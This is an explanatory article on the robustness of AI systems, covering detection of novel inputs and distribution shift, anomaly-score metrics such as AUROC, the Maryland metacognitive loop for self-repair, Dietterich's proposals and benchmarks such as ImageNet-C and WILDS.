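# Robustness of AI systems: detecting unfamiliar situations, self-monitoring and recovery from failure

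## Brittleness and the terms used to describe it

An AI system is brittle if it works well in the situations its designers prepared it for but fails, often abruptly, in others. A program that has read chest X-rays accurately for years may have no category for a disease that appeared last month, and automated car software that handles every vehicle in its training data may have none for a one-wheeled electric board. Such failures often show no outward sign, because the system gives its wrong answer in the usual format. Research on robustness, the opposite of brittleness, includes work on how a system, or a monitor attached to it, could detect that the system is outside its competence and switch to a safer option. Proposals for machines that do this go back at least to 2005.

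### What a model learns and what a test measures

Most AI systems now in use rely on trained models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable settings. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, chooses the values of these settings. To train a classifier, a model that names the object in a photograph, the procedure needs many correctly labelled photographs. It compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the settings to reduce the errors, repeating this until errors are rare. The resulting rule separates the categories in the examples, but it may capture much less than a person knows about them. For example, if every photograph shows either a cat or a truck, the model can tell them apart by detecting wheels alone.

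Developers then check the model on a test set of photographs they kept out of training. These usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a score of 90% means the model gets about nine in ten right among photographs of that sort. The training distribution is the population of situations that the training examples came from, including how often each situation occurs. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017) states the limit formally in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*: learning theory gives guarantees only when P_train = P_test, meaning that the objects in use follow the same distribution as those in training. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, of which there are several types. An input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce is called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

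Dietterich's own example is a classifier of freshwater insects that his group at Oregon State University built around 2010. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects that live in streams because the mix of species indicates how healthy the water is. An expert has to identify every specimen to at least the level of genus, which is slow work. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (named groups such as species or genera), and Dietterich's group trained a model on images of them. In a later conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) puts the model's accuracy at about 90%.

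The group then considered using the model on real samples. US waters hold about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves, twigs and worms. The model assigns every image to one of the 54 taxa it was trained on, so it labels every twig as an insect. The test set contained no twigs and no taxa beyond those 54, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how the model handles either.

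The group tried having the system abstain (decline to answer) when its confidence was low, in the hope that the model would be unsure about objects such as twigs. This worked sometimes. Dietterich reports an equal error rate of more than 20%, which he calls a simple estimate and rounds to 20% in his 2024 talk. At that setting, the system rejects 20% of the images from the 54 taxa as novel and accepts 20% of the images of novel objects as one of the 54. If a sample contains 500 insects from the known taxa and 500 other things, the system discards 100 of the insects and counts 100 of the other things as insects. A fifth of the 500 entries in the final tally then don't belong there, even before counting ordinary mistakes among the rest. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until somebody dealt with novel categories, meaning kinds of thing for which a model has no label because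 training did not include them.

The problem extends beyond Oregon's streams. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for recognising unfamiliar moths, describes most machine-learning models as making a closed-world assumption, meaning that they assume the only categories they will meet in use are those present in training. This is plainly false in biology. The paper cites estimates that 86% of land species remain undescribed, and only 65% of the roughly two million named species have a record in the main international database, so collecting more photographs could not produce a training set that covers every species.

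### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich separates two kinds of ignorance in a system. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that the system can reason about explicitly. Unknown unknowns are aspects that its models do not capture.

Stream samples contain insects that are hard to tell apart and objects, such as leaves, that aren't insects. Calineuria and Doroneuria are stoneflies that look much alike from above. *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010), a paper on a related system from the same group, reports that 26 students and faculty members were shown 50 labelled images of the two and then asked to name 50 more. They got 79% right on average. A classifier with both names on its list can fairly express this doubt by giving one 60% and the other 40%. Given any leaf, it still assigns all the probability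 to insects, because its probabilities cover only the 54 taxa and must add up to 100%.

"Unknown" here means unknown to the system, though people may know the thing well. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich makes this distinction with four nested sets. The innermost is the task, the range of problems the system has to solve. Around it is the modelled universe, everything the system's categories and features can represent. Next is the known universe, everything the designers know about, and then the possible universe, which adds everything else that could happen and is presumably unlimited. For the insect classifier, the task and the modelled universe were the same 54 taxa, because this kind of training produces only the features needed to separate the categories it was given. Leaves and most of the 1,200 US species were in the known universe but outside the modelled one. An insect that no biologist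 has described is outside even the known universe.

Dietterich gives two reasons why enlarging the modelled universe to cover everything cannot fully remedy brittleness. First, nobody can list all the conditions on which an action depends. For example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tailpipe. Second, a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same error rate, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount.

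By Dietterich's account, the modelled universe of large models trained on much of the internet nearly coincides with the known universe, though what they have learned may be unreliable. Broad training also doesn't remove the closed list of answers. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, vision-language models are still biased towards known categories because they work with the limited set of names in the query.

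### Four questions that are easy to run together

Saying that a system should "notice when something is wrong" could mean that it should detect inputs that are unusual compared with the training distribution, recognize wrong outputs, detect faults in a sensor, program or mechanical part, or decide what to do next. A method that does one of these may be useless for the others.

The confusion between unusual inputs and wrong outputs has affected research the most. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that many studies test whether a monitor finds unusual inputs, when its purpose is to stop wrong outputs. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer. This set overlaps with the training distribution, but neither contains the other.

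The paper's example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classifies 93.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. Brightening the photographs by a factor of two lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, a factor of three to 55.2% and a factor of four to 37.9%. Yet the network still labels one photograph of a cat correctly at the highest brightness, so a monitor that rejects strange inputs would discard a correct answer. The network also misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog, and a monitor that checks only for strange inputs would let that error through. Rejecting correct answers makes the system less available, meaning less ready to do its job, while accepting wrong ones makes it less safe.

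Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. A classifier will label it "elephant" because the familiar parts of the animal produce that label and the wings don't affect it. Whether this is a success depends on what the label is for.

The insect example can mislead because novel categories are an exception. The classifier must misname a new species, since the right name is not on its list, so an unusual input of this kind always gives a wrong output. When a change in lighting, weather or camera makes an input unusual, the output is often still correct. The classifier also misnames about one in ten familiar insects, and these errors would remain even if a perfect novelty detector removed every twig.

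Malfunction is a separate problem. A car with a flat tyre or failed power steering may receive ordinary camera images and label every object in them correctly, but it no longer responds to its controls in the way its software is designed for.

None of these answers settles what to do, because the right response depends on the alternatives available, and a detector contains no information about those. Lytle and colleagues could send rejected specimens to a taxonomist, which took only some of the taxonomist's time. A car in moving traffic can't set a doubtful case aside for someone else to examine, and stopping, slowing down and carrying on all carry risks.

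All four questions concern natural variation and accidental faults. Deliberate attack is a different subject, though the two share some detection methods. Dietterich lists robustness to cyberattack separately from robustness to unmodelled phenomena. Guérin and colleagues also separate out inputs that somebody has altered maliciously, and usually imperceptibly, to make a model fail with high confidence. The distinction matters for measurement because one can estimate how often fog occurs and how much it reduces a model's accuracy, but an attacker picks the input that does the most damage, however rare it would be in nature.

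### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors reduce an input x to an anomaly score A(x), which is higher the less x resembles normal inputs. If A(x) is above a threshold τ, the system flags the input and rejects it; otherwise the classifier gives its answer as usual. The detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags.

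Suppose five images of known insects receive the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and five images of novel insects receive 35, 60, 65, 80 and 90. Three choices of threshold give these results:

| Threshold | Novel images flagged | Detection rate | Known images flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 75 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

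At a threshold of 50, the detector misses 20% of the novel images and wrongly flags 20% of the known ones, so its equal error rate is 20%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only scores that better separate novel images from known ones would reduce both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without depending on a particular threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 pairs of one novel and one known image. The novel image with a score of 35 ranks above three known images, those with 60 and 65 rank above four each, and those with 80 and 90 rank above all five. The novel image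 therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

These invented figures are close to real ones. Lytle and colleagues trained their system on nine stonefly taxa and then added ten kinds of invertebrate that were not in the training data. Across three runs, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.875 and the equal error rate between 20% and 23%. A stricter threshold rejected 89.8% of the unfamiliar animals but also 38.9% of the stoneflies. Accuracy rose from 94.5% with no unfamiliar animals present to 96.4% among the stoneflies accepted at the equal error rate, probably because the system had also rejected many poor images. Dietterich describes a worse result in a test with letters of the alphabet, where "A" and "B" were the known categories and the other 24 letters were novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, the detector had to reject half of the known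 ones.

Scores have improved since then. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods on moths from three regions. Unseen species from the same region as the known ones were the hardest to detect, and the best AUROC for them in the main comparison ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 across the regions. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.958 on the Central American part of the same benchmark. Its method draws a separate boundary around each known species, because an unknown insect often looks like one particular known species and the classifier gives it that name with high confidence. But much of the gain seems to come from a stronger underlying network and its training, since one of Chen and colleagues' own methods scored 0.87 in their comparison and 0.95 in the newer one.

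A detector can have a high AUROC and still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. As Chen and colleagues point out, AUROC covers all thresholds, while anyone who uses a detector has to pick one, and taxonomists have time to check only a limited number of flags. Their field collection from an island in Panama has 197 images of novel moths, and the test set of known species for that region has 18,163. A detector that caught all 197 with a false-alarm rate of 5% would also flag about 908 images of known moths, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. On the field images, Tan and colleagues' results show an AUROC of 0.961 but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.388. The second figure is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over settings that catch more and more of the novel moths.

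## Proposals for AI systems that notice and repair their own failures

In 2005, Anderson and Perlis of the University of Maryland proposed that an AI system should deal with the anomalies it detects, rather than just flag them for someone or something else to handle. Their paper, *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, calls brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI. In their view, brittle programs lack any record of what they are supposed to be achieving. One of their examples is an entry in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. Another is a satellite that turned away from Earth on command. It had no instruction to turn back, and no further command could reach it once it had turned. Both problems would have been revealed by simple expectations that the vehicle should be moving forward and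 the satellite should be receiving signals from Earth.

### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis propose the metacognitive loop, a program that runs alongside an ordinary AI system (the "host" in later papers) and supervises it. They name the loop's three steps note, assess and guide.

To note a problem, the loop needs expectations, which are stored predictions about sensor readings, the results of actions and the host's overall performance. An anomaly is any departure from them. Most of the Maryland systems find anomalies with active logic, a formal system in which every inference takes one tick of a clock. When an expected event is due, the program adds it to its list of beliefs. If the sensors report otherwise, the list contains both a statement and its negation, which a simple rule detects. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but active logic counts only the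 inferences the program has actually made, so the program can keep working and treat the contradiction as a sign that something has gone wrong.

Anderson and Perlis illustrate this with a person in a restaurant who expects to see a friend at noon. When noon passes, the belief "I see my friend" enters the list of beliefs and contradicts what the person sees. To assess the anomaly, the loop compares it with a stored list of anomaly types and finds "missed appointment". A second list gives the responses for that type, the first of which is to phone the friend. If no type matches, the loop uses a general response, such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up. Later versions also estimate how severe the anomaly is and whether it needs immediate attention.

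Guiding means putting the chosen response into effect and watching what happens. The response may be as small as correcting one belief or as large as retraining a component. If the problem continues, the system treats it as a new anomaly and runs the loop again. It also treats lack of progress on a goal as an anomaly, which prevents it from spending all its time on a repair that isn't working.

### Tests in a grid, a railway and a tank game

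One test used reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After giving it 10,000 moves to learn a good strategy, the experimenters abruptly changed the values of the rewards. Ordinary learners did worse when the change was larger. A crude version of the loop, which made the learner start learning from scratch after three violated expectations, did better than ordinary learning when the change was large.

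A more elaborate version chose between ignoring the anomaly, adjusting the learner and starting again. If rewards took longer than usual to arrive, it first treated this as a sign that the learner was going round in circles and temporarily made it explore more. If that failed, or if the size of the rewards also differed sharply from expectations, it made the learner start again. This version did best overall but underperformed after medium-sized changes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier claim that a learner with the loop always does at least as well as one without it. Anderson and Perlis describe the gains in words and one graph, and leave the full results to a separate paper. They report that the time between rewards was a very good warning sign and that average reward per move was a poor one.

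The loop was also added to TRAINS-96, a program that takes orders in plain English for a simulated railway. Suppose two trains are at Boston, the user asks for "the Boston train" to go to New York, and the program sends the wrong one. The user says no and repeats the order. The original program sends the same train again. With the loop, the program detects a contradiction, traces it to its choice of train and sends the other one. If Boston has no other train, it asks the user for the train's name. A successor called ALFRED could also ask what an unfamiliar word meant and then carry out the order.

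*The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, describes a computer player that repaired its own strategy in Bolo, a tank game in which players capture gun emplacements called pillboxes. The player's only plan was to drive over a pillbox to capture it, which worked until it met hostile pillboxes that fired on the tank and destroyed it. The player's metacognitive loop compared successful attempts with failed ones and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. The player had no information about which action would reduce armour, so the loop ranked the available actions by a rule of thumb and tried them until it found that firing at the pillbox worked, a solution nobody had programmed.

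This success depended on failures having minor consequences. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues mention in a footnote to *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* that the game provides a new tank after each loss. If a road vehicle searched for a remedy in the same way, its first wrong guess might destroy it.

### A general catalogue of failures

Early versions of the loop contained rules specific to one host, so each new host needed a new loop. Schmill and colleagues set out to build a single loop that would work with any host. They assumed that systems fail in a finite number of ways if the failures are described abstractly enough, so they began to write three linked ontologies (networks of concepts). The first covers indications that something is wrong, the second covers the failures that could explain them, and the third covers responses.

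Suppose the grid learner moves one square and expects a reward there. Its position changes as predicted, but no reward arrives. The violated expectation activates the concept "reward not received" in the network of indications. This concept links to two possible failures, a faulty sensor and a mistaken model of the world. The second links to a more specific diagnosis, that the learner's predictions of reward no longer fit. The linked responses include clearing the learned values and changing one of two learning settings, though Schmill and colleagues concede that one of these changes may not help. The host tries the response with the highest expected utility. If expectations fail again, the loop lowers the rating of that response and of the diagnosis behind it, then tries the next response.

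The earlier versions went straight from indication to response. Schmill and colleagues added the network of failures because one symptom can have several causes, and some causes are suspected only when several symptoms occur together. In Haidarian and colleagues' version the networks are Bayesian, so each new observation changes the probability of every possible failure, and the loop weighs a response's drawbacks against its chance of working.

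ALFRED shows why the diagnosis matters. After the user rejects the wrong train, the program holds two contradictory records of what the user wants. It can delete the older one and continue the conversation. Schmill and colleagues call this a recovery but not a repair, because the program will make the same mistake when the user repeats the order. When the contradiction returns, the loop moves to its other diagnosis and revises the assumption that any train at Boston will do.

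The generality of this scheme remained mostly unproven. Haidarian and colleagues call their results preliminary, and Schmill and colleagues describe the ontologies as very much under development. The host's designer also supplies the initial expectations and the list of possible corrections. The scheme therefore misses any failure that violates no stored expectation, however good its catalogue of failures is.

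Anderson and Perlis's fullest example of assessment is an imaginary Mars rover. It has classified rocks with over 90% accuracy at a desert test site, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". It tests itself on rocks of known type and gets them all right, so it infers that its instruments work and its categories may be wrong. It then sorts the unknown samples into four groups and asks for advice. Scientists on Earth tell it to merge two of the groups and identify another as a new kind of rock. Anderson and Perlis admitted that such a rover was beyond the state of the art, though they thought much of it needed only existing technology. The rover also has an advantage over Dietterich's insect classifier, which cannot answer "unknown". When that classifier labels a twig as a stonefly, it is running normally and violates no expectation about its own operation.

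### Dietterich's eight ideas

Dietterich discussed this problem in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the article that introduced the insect example. It lists eight ideas for making AI robust, four for known unknowns and four for unknown unknowns.

The first four all amount to preparing for an opponent with limited means. Ordinary optimisation often pushes a solution to the edge of what the constraints allow, and this is where the model is most likely to be wrong. Robust optimisation instead picks the plan x whose worst result is best:

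max over x of min over δ of J(x, δ), where the sizes of the errors δ add up to at most B

Here J is the value of the result, δ is the errors the opponent may introduce into the model's numbers, and B is the opponent's budget. Without a budget, the opponent can create a worst case so bad that the plan becomes far too cautious.

Regularisation, the next idea, is already standard in machine learning. It penalises complicated rules during training so that the model doesn't simply memorise its examples. Dietterich cites a proof that for one family of classifiers, linear support vector machines, regularisation is equivalent to training against an opponent who can shift the examples by a limited total distance.

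A planner can also maximise the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, the worst 10% of outcomes averaged 3.94 under a plan chosen this way, compared with 3.06 under another plan, but the chosen plan gave up many of the best outcomes. Protecting the worst fraction α of outcomes is again equivalent to guarding against an opponent, here one who can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by up to 1/α, which is a factor of ten for the worst 10%. Planning this way therefore also protects against errors in the planner's probabilities.

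The last of the four, robust inference, includes methods that reason with a set of probability distributions when the correct one is uncertain. It also includes diagnostic programs that choose the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn. All four ideas require the designers to specify in advance which quantities might be wrong.

For unknown unknowns, Dietterich begins with detecting that a model has failed before the failure causes a serious error. The anomaly score and threshold in the insect example do this. A program can also compare its latest batch of inputs with the previous one, which makes a change easier to detect but delays the warning until the new batch is complete. Dietterich next proposes using causal models. A model that captures what causes what can predict correctly in a new setting as long as the causes stay the same, whereas a correlation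 may disappear.

The seventh idea is to have several ways of doing the same thing. SATzilla, a program for solving logic problems, gives two solvers a few seconds each. If both fail, it uses features of the problem to choose one of seven solvers to run for the remaining time. On a collection of 1,490 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each, it solved 92%, while the best single solver in the comparison solved 80%. SATzilla benefits from solvers being able to check whether they have found a solution. Dietterich points out that a group of trained models cannot check its answers this way.

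His eighth idea is to expand the model, since existing systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing". Each addition may introduce an error that inference can spread, so the developers must keep testing. Compared with the metacognitive loop, the list is strong on preparation, but only one idea is about noticing failures. It includes no method for a system to work out why its own model failed.

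### The Future of Life Institute grants

The Future of Life Institute partly funded the address, using donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project for AI safety research. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, puts the grant at $200,000. The proposal describes a system that first makes sure its actions avoid unsafe outcomes and then looks for the most useful action. Because of its ignorance of unknown unknowns, the system would act cautiously and ask people for help.

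In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) posed two narrower questions for the first year, one of which was whether conformal prediction can cope with novel categories. This method gives a set of labels instead of a single label, chosen to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. For an object that belongs to no known category, the set should ideally be empty. The team trained a network on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. It also tested another type of classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits held out of training. Standard conformal prediction could not reliably detect the novel categories. Kumar reports that one type of classifier even became very confident in its wrong labels as it was trained on more data of the same kind.

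Fern and colleagues also compared eight general-purpose anomaly detectors. They built 25,685 test sets that varied how common the anomalies were, how tightly they clustered, how deeply they lay among the normal cases and how much irrelevant information surrounded them. Isolation forest performed slightly better than the other detectors. It splits the data at random and gives a high score to any case that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest.

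The papers that followed were mostly about detection. One from 2016 explains why such detectors learn from surprisingly few examples, about 500 to 2,000. The team also found that performance then began to decline, which the theory did not explain. Another paper, from 2018, shows how to set a threshold that will, with high probability, catch a chosen share of novel objects, such as 99%. The method needs an estimate of how common novel objects are, and that estimate must not be too low.

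On their final slide, Fern and colleagues ask for collaborators on how to respond to an alarm, which safety action to take and how to prove that the combined system is safe. Dietterich offers only general advice in an interview on the grant page. He says that removing energy from a system is usually a good idea, but that a car that brakes for a blanket of snow on an icy road has to allow for the cars behind it.

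*AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a parallel grant of $255,160 to Percy Liang at Stanford University. Liang proposed to train models that would work across a family of safe conditions, to make models learn the process behind their data, and to run tests during use that would detect when the assumptions behind either method failed and "trigger a reasonable fallback". The grant page lists two papers from 2016. One describes a program that either translates a question correctly into a formal language or abstains. Its guarantee of 100% precision holds only under certain modelling assumptions, though the method also worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. The other is about estimating a model's error without labelled data. Neither paper addresses how to choose a fallback other than abstaining.

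When Marquart (2018) interviewed Liang for *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, Liang's group was tracing predictions back to the training examples that had influenced them. Liang asked what anyone is supposed to do with a system that is 80% reliable, and still wanted systems that could indicate when they can't determine an answer, such as how many painkillers a patient should take.

### Dietterich's assessment in 2024

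Isolation forest, the favourite detector from the 2017 comparison, did badly when researchers applied it to deep networks, which learn their own features from raw images. Dietterich reviewed the evidence in his 2024 talk. In one test, researchers trained a network on 80 categories of photograph and then showed it 20 new ones. Isolation forest, applied to the network's features, had an AUROC of 0.51 and another detector from that comparison had 0.44, so neither was better than guessing. The classifier's highest raw score for any known category was a better signal, with an AUROC of 0.72 in this test and 0.73 to 0.91 in others. Dietterich explains the results with the familiarity hypothesis, under which a low score reflects missing familiar features and not the presence of new ones. He says models trained on very broad data have much better features, but concludes that no method yet detects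 all novelties.

The talk gives similar prominence to hazards that designers didn't foresee. Engineers normally list the known hazards, keep a margin of safety around each and then optimise for cost or weight. Dietterich calls the resulting systems robust yet fragile. They withstand the listed hazards but operate close to their limits, so a small change in conditions can cause a failure that nobody planned for.

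### The organisation around the machine

Dietterich argues that no controller inside the machine can handle disturbances alone. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he treats the people who build, operate and regulate a system as part of it. In an automated car, for example, a driver supervises the controller, an update team changes its software, and regulators set the rules. Disturbances can affect any of these levels, and include budget cuts and staff losses as well as strange objects on the road. Systems tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation, so something has to detect the disturbances and compensate for them, which Dietterich says only people did in 2024.

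He therefore turns to research on high-reliability organisations, which identifies five traits:

- They are preoccupied with failure. Staff assume that the system has faults nobody has seen yet, and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms.
- They are reluctant to simplify, and try to understand a situation fully before settling on an explanation.
- They pay continuous attention to operations.
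- They are committed to resilience, and practise containing errors and improvising solutions.
- They defer to expertise. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, whatever their rank.

These traits come from studies of human organisations. Dietterich applies them to AI by analogy and does not test them on teams that run AI systems. His most specific suggestion for how software could help is to have it detect near misses. Some are easy to record, such as a car entering the safety margin around a known hazard. Others require a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The software reports no problem because the car kept its distance, although only the pedestrian's quick reaction prevented a violation. Detecting such a case requires estimating where the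 pedestrian would have been without the jump, which Dietterich lists as a subject for future research.

Dietterich also sketches how diagnosis could lead to repair. If a novel category caused the anomaly, the developers can collect examples of it and retrain the classifier. If a new kind of obstruction blocked the camera's view, they may need to add another sensor or make the controller more cautious when it is uncertain. A new hazard is harder to address because the system may have no variables that describe it. He recommends that developers keep the whole design process ready to reopen when the world changes.

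Most of the measured work in these programmes went into the noting step of the metacognitive loop. Assessment received the least. The Maryland ontologies were unfinished, and Dietterich's 2024 scheme for diagnosis was a list of cases without experimental results. The Maryland group's systems did carry out repairs, the guiding step, but only in a small grid, a simulated railway and a game in which lost tanks are replaced. Both grant proposals included a response to the alarm, but the papers they list deal mainly with detecting anomalies, estimating error and abstaining.

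## How a change in the data makes a trained model fail

Diagnosis, which the Maryland and Oregon programmes left largely unfinished, begins with working out what has changed, because a remedy for one type of distribution shift may do nothing for another. Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

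P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large pretrained models by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), defines covariate, label and concept shift by which of these factors changes. The arrival of a new category is another case.

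### Four changes at one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a model that labels every chest X-ray either "healthy" or "bacterial pneumonia".

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the hospital might start taking many of its X-rays with portable machines, which produce greyer images. A doctor would read any given image as before, but the model now receives many images of a kind that was rare in training. If the training data include some portable images, the developers can give those more weight, and they need only unlabelled images from the hospital to work out how much.

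In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, the share of patients with pneumonia might rise from 10% in the training data to 30% in winter, while healthy and infected lungs look the same as before. The model's probabilities for pneumonia are then too low. The hospital can correct them without retraining by using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives an image a 40% chance of showing pneumonia, multiplying gives 0.4 × 30/10 = 1.2 for pneumonia and 0.6 × 70/90 = 0.47 for no pneumonia, so the corrected probability of pneumonia is 1.2/1.67, or 72%. This works if the original probabilities were accurate and the hospital knows the new share.

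Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Suppose the hospital adopts a new diagnostic rule, under which faint shadows that used to count as healthy now count as pneumonia. Some of the old labels are now wrong, but a detector of unusual inputs would raise no alarm because the images have not changed. The developers have to relabel old images under the new rule or collect new ones.

A novel category, such as COVID-19 in Dietterich's talk, adds a value of y that the model can't output. Reweighting or rescaling the two existing labels can't produce a third, so the developers have to retrain the model with images of the new disease.

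These changes often occur together. If staff use the portable machines mainly for patients too ill to walk, the greyer images will also show pneumonia more often, and a correction for covariate shift alone will be inaccurate.

### Reweighting the training data

The correction for covariate shift, importance weighting, follows from the definition. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and let P_test be the distribution in use. Then:

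average loss in use = Σ P_test(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

= Σ P_train(x) P(y | x) × [P_test(x) / P_train(x)] × ℓ(x, y)

The second line is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x). P(y | x) is the same in both lines because covariate shift leaves it unchanged. The developers can therefore train for the new conditions using the old labelled images.

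Suppose portable images make up 50 of 1,000 training images but half of the images in use. Each portable image gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The 50 portable images now supply half the total weight, so a few odd ones can distort the result. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones.

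If the training data contain no portable images, P_train(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. With no such examples to multiply, the weighted average leaves out half of the cases the model will be used on. Theory about newer models has the same limit. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees for pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, assuming that any test case could have appeared in the pretraining data.

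*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, distinguishes between subpopulation shift and domain generalisation. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every group the model will meet, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the model has to work on sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. Reweighting can address subpopulation shift, but domain generalisation depends on whether what the model learned from other sources happens to apply to the new one.

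### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of the input that accompanies the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Suppose half of the training X-rays show pneumonia, and one ward's machine prints a small letter in the corner of its images. The letter is on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the healthy ones, so it agrees with the label 95% of the time. The shadow on the lung, the real sign of disease, gives the right label 85% of the time. Training that only reduces errors will make the model rely more on the letter than on the shadow.

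Learning both features doesn't help. If they are independent for patients with the same diagnosis, the best rule multiplies the odds from each, which are 19 to 1 for the letter and about 5.7 to 1 for the shadow. When the two disagree, the combined odds favor the letter by about 3.4 to 1, so the model always follows the letter. At a second hospital, all wards share the machines, so the letter agrees with the label only 50% of the time. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, although the shadow alone would still give 85%. Its stated confidence is 99% when the features agree and 77% when they don't, which averages 88% at the second hospital. Testing on data from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the model's accuracy there is 95%.

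This is strictly a concept shift, even though the disease looks the same, because the letter is part of x and P(y | x) has changed. Developers who know about the letter can still repair the model with the old data, because the letter disagrees with the label in 5% of the training images. Giving those images a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0.53 would make the letter useless for predicting the label. This repair would not work if the letter had agreed with the label in every training image.

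### What the benchmarks of 2019 to 2021 measured

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image set with 1,000 categories. For each corruption, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios, expressed as a percentage.

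ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, so the improvement on clean photographs only partly carried over to corrupted ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured just the increase in errors caused by corruption, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

Koh and colleagues studied changes in data that arise in practice. Some of their results for models trained in the standard way are below. The macro F1 score combines missed and false identifications and gives every species equal weight.

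| Task | Change in use | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Unseen hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | Unseen cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing method and class names in code | Unseen projects | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |

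The table can't show how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out others with no drop, including one on recognising objects for automated driving in different locations. Where they could, they checked that the new data were not simply harder. For example, a wheat-head detector trained on European fields scored 49.6% on fields elsewhere, but 63.3% when its training data included some of those fields.

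They also tried three training methods for resisting shift. One penalises differences between sources in the features the network computes, another favours features for which the same final classifier works best in every source, and the third, Group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group. On the tissue slides, all three did worse on average than standard training, though results varied widely between runs. The clear gain was on toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The shift in that task is a subpopulation shift, meaning that the training data include the groups on which the model does worst.

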